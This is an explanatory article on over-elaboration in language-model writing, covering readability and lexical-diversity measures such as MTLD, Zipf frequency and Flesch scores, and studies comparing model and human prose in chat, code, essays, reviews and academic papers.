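# Over-elaboration in language models: complex wording that hides shallow content

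## What is over-elaboration, and how is it measured?

Over-elaboration is wording more complex than its content needs, so that a plainer version would lose nothing. People have complained about it in lawyers, officials and academics for generations, and now make the same complaint about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model may answer an everyday question with rare words, strings of nouns and sentences that need a second reading. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) describe a widespread sense that the problem has recently got worse.

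Complex wording makes a text harder to read, and readers can also mistake it for depth. Depth here means the specific claims, reasons, evidence and new ideas that a text gives a reader. Someone who has worked hard to get through a paragraph may assume it had substance. Testing that assumption requires separate measures of wording and depth, and wording is much easier to measure.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies what automatic graders prefer by pairing plain answers with versions that exaggerate a single fault. For a question about the health benefits of regular exercise, the plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The jargon-filled version begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" and ends "and promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization."

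It takes a minute to decode. "Hemodynamic" refers to blood flow, homeostasis is a steady state, and systolic and diastolic are the two pressures in a blood-pressure reading, so the first half means that exercise keeps blood pressure steady by regulating blood pressure. A reader expects a mechanism after "through" but gets the same fact again. "BMI normalization" means a healthy body weight. Only "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells, names a process missing from the plain sentence. A physiologist might want that detail, but a person who asked why exercise is good for them probably can't use it, so over-elaboration always depends a little on who is reading. This form of over-elaboration is called padding, which is using more or grander words than the meaning requires.

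Wording can also become complex through compression, the packing of meaning into too few words, as in stacked nouns and dropped connectives. *When Students Write with AI* (Yang and Lin, 2026) collects anonymised samples from undergraduate theses and research papers that power electronics students wrote with AI help. One student's sentence about a method ends with "the requirement-to-check-to-decision loop." The reader has to guess how the parts relate, for example whether a failed check sends the designer back to the design or to the requirement. Yang, who teaches technical writing, and Lin, who teaches engineering, judge the phrase to be an AI coinage, since engineers have no such term. They think the student simply meant an engineering design workflow.

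### Length, technical terms and mistakes

Over-elaboration is different from length, though the two are easy to confuse. A long answer can use short, common words, whether it is tedious or just has a lot to cover, while the student's loop is over-elaborate in only a few words. For this reason, Bharadwaj and colleagues treat verbosity and jargon as distinct faults, and they add vagueness as another. Their example of vagueness, that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", is shallow but easy to read.

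Technical terms are harder to judge. Power engineers write "zero-voltage switching" because the phrase refers to one exact way of operating a circuit, and any everyday substitute would be longer or less precise. Yang and Lin accept standard terms like this but object to sophisticated wording that adds no precision. A writer can therefore test a term by replacing it with plainer wording and checking whether an informed reader loses anything. This is a good test, but it needs an informed reader, and Yang and Lin's main worry is that students often lack the expertise to apply it to their own drafts.

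Factual error is also distinct from over-elaboration, although a sentence can have both. Another student in their sample wrote that safety-critical systems need higher "ZVS reliability", while current stress matters more in charging or energy-conversion systems. The sentence reads smoothly, but ZVS (zero-voltage switching) reliability is not a recognised quantity, and the comparison fails because a charging system is an energy-conversion system and may also be safety-critical. Simplifying the wording would not correct these mistakes, whereas the inflated exercise sentence could be entirely true as written.

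### How a language model learns to write

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of mostly human text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next word, so it learns to imitate human prose, good and bad. Post-training then changes which continuations it is likely to produce. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person chose. Developers use these records to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the person's choice. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores, so a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores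 highly. In verifiable-reward training, the reward is instead based on a checkable result, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose. An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares texts in place of a person.

### Counting different words

Researchers divide complex wording into several properties and measure each one on its own. Lexical diversity is how varied a text's vocabulary is. The oldest measure of it is the type-token ratio, the number of different words (types, V) over the total number of words (tokens, N):

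TTR = V / N

A text that never repeats a word scores 1. The plain and inflated exercise sentences both score 1, so the ratio can't distinguish them. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, which is different from how difficult it is.

The ratio also has the well-known defect of falling as a text grows, because every word raises N while only a new word raises V, and writers soon reuse "the", "of" and the names of whatever they are discussing. Suppose a 100-word passage contains 70 different words, a ratio of 0.70. If the next hundred words bring in 40 new ones, the ratio for the whole is 110/200, or 0.55, though the writer's vocabulary hasn't shrunk. Comparing long chatbot answers with short human ones this way would make the chatbot seem repetitive simply because its answers are longer.

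The measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD, gets round this by asking how far a reader can go before repetition sets in. The program starts at the first word and recalculates the type-token ratio after each one. When the ratio drops to a threshold, usually 0.72, the program closes that stretch of text, counts it as one "factor", and starts again from the next word. The leftover words at the end count as a fraction of a factor:

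partial factor = (1 − TTR of the leftover words) / (1 − 0.72)

MTLD = N / (number of factors)

Suppose a 300-word text has four complete factors and a remainder whose ratio is 0.86. The remainder counts as 0.14/0.28, or half a factor, so the score is 300/4.5, about 67 words. The program then repeats the procedure from the end of the text to the beginning and averages the two results. Very short texts have too few words for the calculation. *Reviews Matter* (2018), which applied it to 28 million chapters of fan fiction, set a minimum of 100 words. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* also uses MTLD to measure vocabulary, in two groups of essays that differed in average length.

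Bestgen's *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* tested how well ten measures cope with differences in text length, comparing 411 essays by learners of English with shortened versions of the same essays. The plain type-token ratio did very badly, and so did three formulas that try to correct it with square roots or logarithms. MTLD held up well, as did the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which slides a window of, say, 50 words along the text and averages the ratio inside it. The steadiest was HD-D, the type-token ratio expected in a random sample of a fixed number of words from the text, 50 in this test. But Bestgen also found that MTLD, MATTR and HD-D each depend on an arbitrary setting (the threshold, window size or sample size), and that changing it can change which of two texts comes out as more diverse. Most studies skip this problem, which makes small differences between writers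 on a single measure somewhat suspect.

Even the meaning of "different word" varies. Bestgen counted "is" and "was" as two types, while Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, counted all forms of a verb as one. They also split diversity into six dimensions: the usual ratio, the length of the text, the number of different words, how evenly repetitions are spread across the vocabulary, how far apart they fall, and how many of the words share a meaning. The last dimension is directly relevant to padding, because a writer who uses "exercise", then "physical activity", then "bodily exertion" raises the type-token ratio while still talking about one thing.

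### Rare words and late-learned words

Lexical sophistication is how rare, long or late-learned a text's words are. For rarity, researchers look up how often each word occurs in some large collection of text. Raw counts are awkward because the commonest words are many thousands of times as frequent as the rare ones, so many studies use the Zipf scale, a logarithm:

Zipf value = log₁₀(occurrences per million words) + 3

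The Zipf scale runs from about 1 for very rare words to 7 for words like "the", according to *The Children and Young People’s Books Lexicon (CYP-LEX)*. In the film and television subtitle counts in *How adults’ experience with words changes over time*, "jump" occurs 69.82 times per million words, a Zipf value of 4.8, and "iconoclast" occurs 0.02 times, a value of 1.3. A text's score is the average value of its words, and a lower score means rarer words.

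Age of acquisition is the age at which people learn a word. The standard figures for English come from Kuperman, Stadthagen-Gonzalez and Brysbaert, who asked online volunteers to estimate the age at which they first understood each word. *Corpus-based age of word acquisition* reports that the list covers more than 30,000 words and that each volunteer was given 300. Adults' memories of early childhood are a questionable basis for a measurement, and *The developmental English Lexicon Project (d-ELP)* also includes ages from a three-choice vocabulary test given to students from fourth grade through university.

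Rare words usually have a later age of acquisition, but not always. "Alphabet" occurs only 2.49 times per million words in the subtitles (Zipf 3.4), yet volunteers rated it among the earliest words they learned, and almost nobody has trouble understanding it.

How rare a word is also depends on the text used for comparison. "Lipolysis" is presumably rare in film subtitles but ordinary in a physiology journal. Clark and colleagues therefore compared chatbot conversation with film subtitles, talk about code with the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and essays with Wikipedia. They also counted "unattested pairs", neighbouring words that never occur side by side in the reference collection, per 1,000 pairs. This count can catch a strange phrase made of common words. A related statistic, perplexity, measures how unpredictable a whole sequence is, which makes it similar to the measures researchers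 use for novelty.

### The Flesch formula, worked through

Rudolf Flesch published his reading ease score in 1948, and it is still the most familiar number in the field; Microsoft Word will calculate it. It takes only two quantities from the text:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher means easier. Scores of 60 to 70 suit readers of about 13 to 15, and anything under 30 is very difficult.

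The plain exercise sentence has 9 words and 15 syllables, an average of 1.67 syllables per word, so its score is 206.835 − 9.135 − 141.0, or 56.7. The inflated sentence has 16 words, counting "systolic/diastolic" as two, and 53 syllables, with five each in "hemodynamic", "homeostasis" and "normalization". It averages 3.31 syllables per word, so its score is 206.835 − 16.24 − 280.24, or −89.6. The score can be negative because the scale has no lower limit.

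The formula measures only a sentence's form. Shuffling the words of the inflated sentence produces gibberish: "Lipolysis through and BMI homeostasis promotes regulation physical for adipocyte systolic/diastolic normalization activity hemodynamic facilitates." The score is still −89.6, because the words and syllables are the same. Replacing "healthy" with "deadly" in the plain sentence makes it say that exercise maintains deadly blood pressure, but the score stays at 56.7.

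The student's sentence about the loop shows a different weakness. It has 26 syllables, but it has 15 words if the program splits words at hyphens and 10 if it doesn't.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, plain | 9 | 15 | 56.7 |
| Exercise, inflated | 16 | 53 | −89.6 |
| Exercise, inflated and shuffled | 16 | 53 | −89.6 |
| The loop, hyphens split | 15 | 26 | 45.0 |
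| The loop, hyphenated terms as single words | 10 | 26 | −23.3 |

A sentence that Yang and Lin single out as needlessly hard gets a respectable Flesch score of 45 when its hyphenated words are split. Most of its words are short. The difficulty comes from how they fit together, which syllable counts don't measure. The Flesch score responds strongly to padding with long words but can miss compression altogether.

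Yang and Lin used the formula to compare three expert papers from 2001 to 2004 with three recent AI-assisted student texts. The expert papers scored between 38.1 and 45.7, and the student texts between 16.1 and 22.3. Average sentence length hardly differed (16.1 words against 16.9) and accounts for less than one point of the gap. Nearly all the rest comes from word length, which averaged 1.73 to 1.80 syllables in the expert papers and 1.97 to 2.06 in the student texts. The comparison can only illustrate a pattern, because it covers just six texts, chosen by the researchers and written two decades apart on different subjects. Some of the extra syllables may also come from terms the students needed.

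The Flesch formulas were also developed using passages that people wrote, presumably to be understood, and nothing guarantees that machine output is written that way. According to *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021), Flesch fitted his formula to a standard reading test for American children in grades 3 to 7. A later variant, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, uses the same two quantities to estimate a school grade, and its makers derived it from tests on 531 Navy personnel. Tanprasert and Kauchak took text from a program that simplifies news articles and inserted a full stop at random into every sentence. The estimated grade fell from 5.0 to 1.4. When they also replaced the longest word in each sentence with "the", it fell to 0.2, the level of a child just starting school, even though these changes had badly damaged the text.

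### Measuring the shape of a sentence

Syntactic complexity is how long and nested the grammatical structures of sentences are. Measuring it requires a parser, a program that works out which word each word depends on. An adjective depends on its noun, a subject on its verb. The main verb depends on nothing and is the root of the sentence. Dependency length is the distance between a word and the word it depends on:

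dependency length = |position of the word − position of the word it depends on|

In "Daily exercise lowers blood pressure", the four links between words are 1, 1, 1 and 2 places long, an average of 1.25. "Exercise that people take daily lowers blood pressure" has the same content, but "exercise" is five places from its verb, and the seven links average 15/7, or 2.14. Long links make a sentence harder to read because the reader must hold the first word in memory until the second arrives. Clark and colleagues quote a Claude Sonnet 5 reply about a guitar, where eight words, including "because you're still 'deciding'", separate "guitar" from its verb, "teaches".

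Longer sentences leave room for longer links, so the raw average link length partly measures sentence length again. Clark and colleagues correct for this by sorting sentences into five bands, from 1–5 words up to 21–30, and comparing sentences within the same band. One drawback is that they discard sentences of more than 30 words.

Parse-tree depth measures nesting in a sentence. The main verb has a value of 0, every other word has a value one higher than the word it depends on, and the largest value is the sentence's parse-tree depth. "Daily exercise lowers blood pressure" has a depth of 2, and the longer version has a depth of 3 because "people" depends on "take", which depends on "exercise", which depends on "lowers". Parse-tree depth does not measure depth of content.

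Measures of length and nesting suit sentences that grow by adding clauses, but much difficult prose doesn't grow that way. Biber and Gray (2011) studied large collections of conversation and professional academic writing and found that conversation is more complex if complexity means clauses inside clauses. Academic writers instead pack phrases into noun phrases. Biber and Gray call this style "compressed" and prose with many clauses "elaborated", a neutral grammatical label that doesn't imply excess. Compressed prose is also less explicit about how its parts relate, according to *The historical shift of scientific academic prose in English*, which analyses academic writing's move towards this style over the past century.

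Dependency length is close to useless for detecting compressed phrases. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 used the phrase "horror movie soundtrack generator" in a reply to a user. If each noun depends on the next, every link in that phrase has length 1, the lowest possible value. Spelling the relations out as "a generator of soundtracks for horror movies" raises the average slightly, to 1.17. Researchers therefore have to count compression directly, and Clark and colleagues count any run of three or more nouns that modify one another. Such runs are hard to read partly because readers can group the nouns in more than one way.

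They count three other constructions that shorten a sentence at the reader's expense:

- relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate";
- verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it";
- lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in an objection that "misunderstands" something.

For comparison, they also count the relative clauses that keep "that". The parser finds both kinds of relative clause. It only identifies candidates for the noun-verbs and lifeless subjects, and a second program filters them, so those counts include errors from both programs.

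### From complex to needlessly complex

These numbers measure how complex a text is, but not whether the complexity was necessary, since a difficult idea may need a difficult sentence. Measuring over-elaboration by the definition requires comparing two versions of the same content.

People can write the plainer version by hand, but this is slow. Clark and colleagues automated it by using a translation program to turn each AI-written sentence into Japanese and back into English. This should change the wording but keep the content. If stacked nouns, for example, are rarer in the result, then English had another way to make the point and the model didn't use it. But translation programs also pull any text towards common phrasing, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge, so they would remove a well-judged unusual phrase along with a pointless one. A program that loses part of the meaning will also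 make the original seem more over-elaborate than it was. The method probably suits grammar better than vocabulary, because a faithful translation would keep "adipocyte lipolysis" as a technical term even if the person who asked about exercise had no use for it.

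## Do language models write more elaborately than people do?

In most comparisons so far, recent language models write more elaborately than people. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on what researchers count and whose writing they compare the models with. Clark and colleagues ran the widest test of current models, collecting text from 14 of them in September and October 2026. Nine are at or near the state of the art: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), GLM-5 from Z.ai and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI. The other five are much smaller: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and three of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI.

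### Fourteen models in chat, code and essays

Twelve of the models chatted about ten everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user, with instructions to write short, casual messages. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five public software projects and explained their fixes to a simulated owner. All 14 wrote essays for seven school assignments, ten for each.

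The models' essays were compared with 2,934 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, who had written on the same seven assignments and scored 5 or 6 out of 6. All nine larger models used more rare word sequences than the students did. They also more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject. An essay by Claude Opus 5.5, for example, mentions "the exact skills the worksheet hoped to teach."

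The student essays are the only human baseline for rare word pairs and lifeless subjects. Clark and colleagues define a rare pair in chat or code as one that never occurs in their collections of film subtitles and StackExchange posts, so those collections can't provide a baseline for rare pairs. They didn't score either collection for lifeless subjects.

In conversation, most of the nine models also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than the subtitles did. This evidence is weaker because part of the gap probably comes from the subject and setting. Screenwriters write lines for actors to speak, and film characters seldom explain topics such as the costs of renting and buying a home. The essay comparison is fairer because the models and the students had the same assignments, although the students were schoolchildren and nobody asked the models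 to write like them.

Translating a model's text into Japanese and back avoids having to find comparable people, because it compares the text with a paraphrase of itself. Clark and colleagues chose Japanese because languages unrelated to English tend to produce more varied paraphrases. For example, Kimi K2.5 wrote "the job you hate". Japanese puts the describing clause before the noun and has no word for "that" in such clauses, so the Japanese version keeps the meaning but doesn't show whether the English included "that". When translating back into English, the translation program supplies its own wording, usually something common.

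Most of the features that round-trip translation reduced are signs of compression rather than padding. Rare word pairs, and unpredictable word sequences in general, became less common for almost all of the nine larger models in all three settings. The same was largely true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" became more common, so the models had been leaving out optional words that the translation program added. In chat and code, translation also tended to reduce stacked nouns and shorten grammatical dependencies.

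Translation pulls any text towards common phrasing, so some of this change could come from the method, but results from the small models suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Text from the Llama models and the base version of Olmo, which has had only pretraining, changed little or not at all on the rare-sequence measures. Text from Olmo Think, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, changed as much as text from the frontier models. The Olmo version trained to follow instructions fell in between. If translation alone caused the effect, text from the three Olmo versions should have changed by similar amounts. The pattern also suggests that the elaborate wording develops after pretraining.

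The effects were smaller in essays. Dependencies stayed the same length after translation or grew slightly, and stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Each essay answered a single prompt, while most chats ran to 12 turns, so Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges lead models to compress their prose. Comparing early and late replies in the same chats would be a simple test. Another possibility is that models have seen so many school essays that they can easily imitate them.

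The coding sessions show how hard a compressed style can be for others to understand. In one of them, Claude Opus 5 reported four times that its tests were "verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, so the model presumably meant that each new test had failed on the old code, which confirms that the test detects the bug. The phrase is shorter than this explanation, but the owner of the code has to work out what it means.

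Models also differ, even within one company. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on measures linked to reading difficulty. In eight of these, the 95% uncertainty intervals did not overlap. The exact count deserves little weight because each model contributed only ten conversations, five coding sessions and 70 essays, and the measures are partly redundant. But the direction is consistent enough to show that a newer model can be easier to read than an older one.

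### Nouns and sentence structure

Researchers had already found a dense, noun-heavy style in earlier models. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, the first 500 words of human texts and had them write the next 500. Each model's continuation can be compared with the human writer's own, which has the same subject, genre and opening.

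According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the models trained to follow instructions used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "regulation" from "regulate") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. They used present participial clauses, such as "suggesting a clear trend" at the end of a sentence, 2 to 5 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

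Newer models write in a similar way. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied text that GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to continue 1,227 research articles. They compared it with reports that statistics students wrote before ChatGPT was widespread and with 278 published articles by statisticians. The models used longer words than either group, and more nominalisations, participles, adverbs and adjectives before nouns. The statisticians, who had the most expertise, more often used a plain "is" as the main verb.

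But the genres didn't match. The models continued articles from many fields, while about a third of the statisticians' articles came from a magazine for general readers. The researchers had also removed sections with a lot of mathematics.

Models also favour nouns and adjectives when they write essays. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and 50% fewer pronouns in models' essays than in people's. When models made only minimal edits to existing essays, adjectives still rose by 40 to 87%. People who revised essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

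In scientific writing, however, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more compounds in the human texts, while the models used more adverbial clauses and negations. This may not contradict the result for chat, because Clark and colleagues counted only runs of three or more nouns, and a count of all compounds would include ordinary pairs such as "blood pressure". Scientists also need many compounds to name the things they study. The differences in the scientific texts were modest. A statistical model using all the measured features scored 0.65 at telling human and model texts apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

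Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025) conclude in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* that people tend to write simpler sentences than models do. They analysed nearly 468,000 texts by people and 11 models in eight domains: research abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia. The averages for individual models support a narrower conclusion.

| Writer | Words per sentence | Parse-tree depth | Dependency length |
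|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.5 | 6.83 | 2.41 |
| GPT-2, always the likeliest next word | 79.6 | 16.59 | 5.15 |
| GPT-2, next word drawn at random | 22.5 | 6.76 | 2.56 |
| ChatGPT, next word drawn at random | 20.0 | 6.75 | 2.32 |
| GPT-4, next word drawn at random | 19.1 | 6.56 | 2.44 |
| Llama 2 Chat, next word drawn at random | 23.1 | 7.05 | 2.48 |

"Drawn at random" here means that likelier words have a better chance of selection. GPT-2, released in 2019, tended to fall into loops when it always took the likeliest word, and a parser can treat a loop as one very long sentence. Its type-token ratio with that setting was 0.10, against 0.64 for people, which is consistent with such loops. With random drawing, GPT-2's parse trees were about as deep as people's, and those of ChatGPT and GPT-4 were slightly shallower. So people's sentences were clearly simpler than those of some older models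 on some settings but, as Zanotto and Aroyehun acknowledge, not clearly simpler than those of the best models in the collection.

The table may also make GPT-4's writing look simpler than it is. Its dependencies were slightly longer than people's even though its sentences were more than four words shorter, and shorter sentences leave less room for long dependencies. Sorting the sentences by length first, as Clark and colleagues did, might have revealed a difference that the average doesn't show.

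### Is the vocabulary more varied, or less?

Findings conflict most clearly on lexical diversity. Kendro and colleagues gave 240 people and four ChatGPT models an exam question about whether it is better to have broad knowledge of many subjects or to specialise in one. People used about 38 different words in an average stretch of 50. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 used about 41, and the two newest models, ChatGPT-4.5 and o4 mini, used 44 and 45.

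The writers' education made no measurable difference to their scores. Those with doctorates scored about the same as those who had finished only high school. But the writers earned a flat fee for an online task and may not have been trying to impress anyone.

There was little sign that the extra variety came from padding the essays with synonyms. The models' essays contained only slightly more words that share a meaning, and on this measure ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.5 did not differ significantly from any of the human groups.

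Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found that language models used a less varied vocabulary than people in peer reviews, but slightly longer words. They had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to two leading AI conferences and compared the results with the official human reviews. The human reviews had a type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) of 0.73, while the models' ratios ranged from 0.57 to 0.70. The models' average word length was as high as 6.61 letters, compared with 5.80 for people.

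The model reviews were also harder to read by the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Human reviews scored 13.1, roughly the first year of university, while Llama-3.3-70B's scored 25.4. If Llama's words averaged two syllables, its sentences would have to average about 45 words to reach that score. Missing full stops after bullet points could explain some of this, but Li and colleagues attribute it to unusually long sentences and many words of several syllables. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to people at 13.7. On the Gunning Fog index, which combines sentence length with the share of words of three or more syllables, its reviews were slightly easier to read than the human ones (14.2 against 14.7). They were also the longest, averaging 516 words, so the longest reviews were not the hardest to read.

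The essays and the reviews gave opposite results for diversity partly because the plain type-token ratio falls as a text grows, and the models' reviews averaged 194 to 516 words against 155 for people. Kendro and colleagues avoided this problem by using fixed-size windows. But length can't be the full explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B had both the shortest reviews of any model and the lowest ratio. Another reason is that reviews use the same headings every time, such as novelty and clarity, while an essay about broad knowledge doesn't have to follow a set pattern.

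In the earlier research that Kendro and colleagues survey, older ChatGPT models often used a less varied vocabulary than people, and newer ones a more varied one. Wen and Laporte (2025), for instance, found this pattern in narratives of personal experience, with ChatGPT-3.5 below people and ChatGPT-4 above them.

The same model can use more or less varied vocabulary than people do, depending on its settings. In Zanotto and Aroyehun's data, human text had a type-token ratio of 0.64. One version of Mistral-7B had a ratio of 0.24 when it always chose the most likely next word, and 0.85 with random sampling and a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. If a study doesn't report such settings, it is hard to tell whether it measured a property of the model or of its configuration.

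Researchers can also measure variety within a text or across many texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared whole collections and found that people use a wider range of both words and phrases than models do. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its large collection of model text and 870 times in the human one. This is compatible with the essay result, since a model may use a wide range of words in one essay and then use the same range in the next thousand.

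A varied vocabulary can still consist of familiar words. Zanotto and Aroyehun looked up what share of people know each word and found almost no difference between human and model writing. About 98% of the population would know the typical word in both. The human writers' words were, if anything, very slightly less familiar. A few conspicuous words such as "palpable" may not show up in an average like this, but the result suggests that obscure vocabulary was not the main difficulty with the models of 2019 to 2023.

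### Whose writing counts as human?

The same model can seem more elaborate than people in one genre and plainer in another. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had Llama and Mistral models continue Wikipedia articles and news stories, and answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", an online forum for simple explanations. Measured by grade level, Llama's Wikipedia articles were harder to read than the originals, but its forum answers were easier than those written by people, who presumably don't always write as simply as the forum's name suggests.

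The models' scores also varied less, and the human collections contained more extremely difficult articles. Models can therefore look more elaborate than people on average even when people wrote the hardest texts.

A publication's house style can also distort comparisons between human and AI writing. *The Economist* had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its own articles from summaries, and compared human and AI texts over 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. In the passage that Gruber (2026) quotes on the blog Daring Fireball, the magazine says it used articles from three American news organisations, including CNN and the *New York Times*, as a second comparison. Without these, it could have mistaken its own style for normal human writing, and any departure from that style for a quirk of AI.

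The prompt is another source of variation. In the continuation experiments, the models were told to match the style, tone and diction of a human opening. Clark and colleagues' chatbots were told to be "helpful, natural, and engaged", and the models that wrote the essays had no guidance on style. Instructions may matter less than one would expect, though. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that prompting only marginally reduced some of ChatGPT's differences from human writers.

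Purely human writing is also becoming harder to find. Colando and colleagues analysed 1,619 reports from the same statistics course between 2021 and 2025. The students' words became longer and their participles more frequent, each by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the earlier reports varied. "Enhance" appeared 14 times in the reports from 2021 and 2022 and 122 times in those from 2024 and 2025, while "underscore" rose from 0 to 35. If researchers use recent student work as a human baseline, some of it may be AI-written, which would make the gap between human and AI writing look too small. The same problem could affect the peer-review comparison, since some of its human reviews date from the 2025 conference season.

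### Academic prose was already getting denser

Using only older texts would avoid this problem, but human writing also changes without AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from all 44 meetings of CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. The figures below are medians across papers, and the MTLD score, which measures lexical diversity, covers only the first 1,500 words of each paper.

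| Year | Flesch reading ease | Letters per word | Nominalisations per 10,000 words | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 35.2 | 5.2 | 550 | 64.8 |
| 2020 | 32.3 | 5.3 | 513 | 93.6 |
| 2023 | 28.3 | 5.4 | 552 | 91.8 |
| 2026 | 18.6 | 5.8 | 663 | 128.9 |

Reading ease fell by 2.9 points in the 38 years to 2020, then by another 4 points in the next three years. Language models can't explain the second drop, because it came before the 2024 meeting, the first whose authors could have used them widely. Authors submitted their papers for that meeting in September 2023. Vocabulary had also been growing more varied for decades, so a high diversity score is not in itself a sign that a language model was used.

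Kosch and colleagues compared the papers of 2024 to 2026 with those of the previous three years. Reading ease fell by almost 10 points after 2023. Word length, reading ease and lexical diversity each changed more than in any of the 37 earlier shifts the team measured the same way. They conclude that language models sped up an existing trend.

The timing fits that interpretation, but it doesn't show how much of the later fall is due to AI. CHI nearly tripled in size over the period, which brought in new authors, and in 2021 it replaced its page limit with a word limit. Paper length doesn't seem to be responsible, because words grew longer by about the same amount in short and long papers. The 2026 figure comes from a single meeting, and Kosch and colleagues treat it as provisional.

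One of the recent changes resembles the compression in chatbot replies. The word "of" became much less common after 2023, as one would expect if writers were turning phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" into "user interface adaptation". Whatever the cause, human writing is changing, so a researcher who compared the same elaborate model text with CHI papers from 2010 would find a wider gap than one who used papers from 2026.

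## Does the more elaborate text say more?

Sometimes it does, but elaborate wording is a poor guide to how much a text says. Experts who mark AI-written work have found very weak content written in good language. But newer models seem to have raised weak student writers' marks for content, and a dense sentence can carry more meaning per word than a loose one.

The most direct way to judge depth is to have experts mark a text against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The rubric can have separate points for substance and language, but marking is slow, so these studies are usually small. Researchers can also count the claims a text makes or check whether it takes a side. Larger studies tend to rely on outcomes, such as whether a journal published a paper, but outcomes depend on much more than the depth of the writing. The most detailed method is annotation, in which readers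 highlight each passage that is empty, irrelevant or wrong.

### Passages that editors marked as empty

Before the annotation study in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people, mostly from writing, linguistics and language technology, to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, five too little information for the length, and only one needlessly complex words.

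The team turned the answers into seven labels. Three professional copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, applied them to news articles and to short answers to search queries. People wrote some of the articles, and Claude, GPT-4o or o1-pro wrote the others.

| Label | What it covers | Texts with the label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Content that doesn't serve the question or purpose | 69% | 0.24 |
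| Density | Many words and little information | 49% | 0.55 |
| Factuality | False or misleading claims | 31% | 0.75 |
| Bias | One-sided text, or a missing point of view | 33% | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and stock patterns | 75% | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation | 51% | 0.51 |
| Tone | Unsuitable tone, unnatural phrasing, wordiness, needlessly complex words | 71% | 0.24 |

The agreement score, Gwet's AC1, is 1 if the editors always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Shaib and colleagues treat any score above 0.5 as reliable. By that standard, editors can reliably recognise text with too little information, but not irrelevant text.

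The editors often highlighted the same passages, with an overlap of 64% to 80% between each pair. But their agreement on whether a whole text was slop was low, scoring only 0.07 to 0.21. They gave that verdict before they began highlighting, which may explain part of the difference. It also seems that people can see the same fault and disagree about how much it matters.

Each of the seven labels made a text more likely to be judged slop. Relevance was the strongest predictor, followed closely by density and tone. In the short answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. The tone label covers complex words along with several other faults, so the results can't show how much complex words contributed.

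Two examples from the editors' guide show why complexity and emptiness need separate labels. The example of complex words is an imagined general article about gardening that includes the sentence "phenolic compounds in certain cultivars exhibit antimicrobial properties" and continues in the same style. Most gardeners would need a dictionary, but the sentence does claim that some plant varieties contain chemicals that protect them from harmful microbes. The example of low density is a sentence that begins "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation". All its words are familiar, but after 33 of them the reader still doesn't know the subject.

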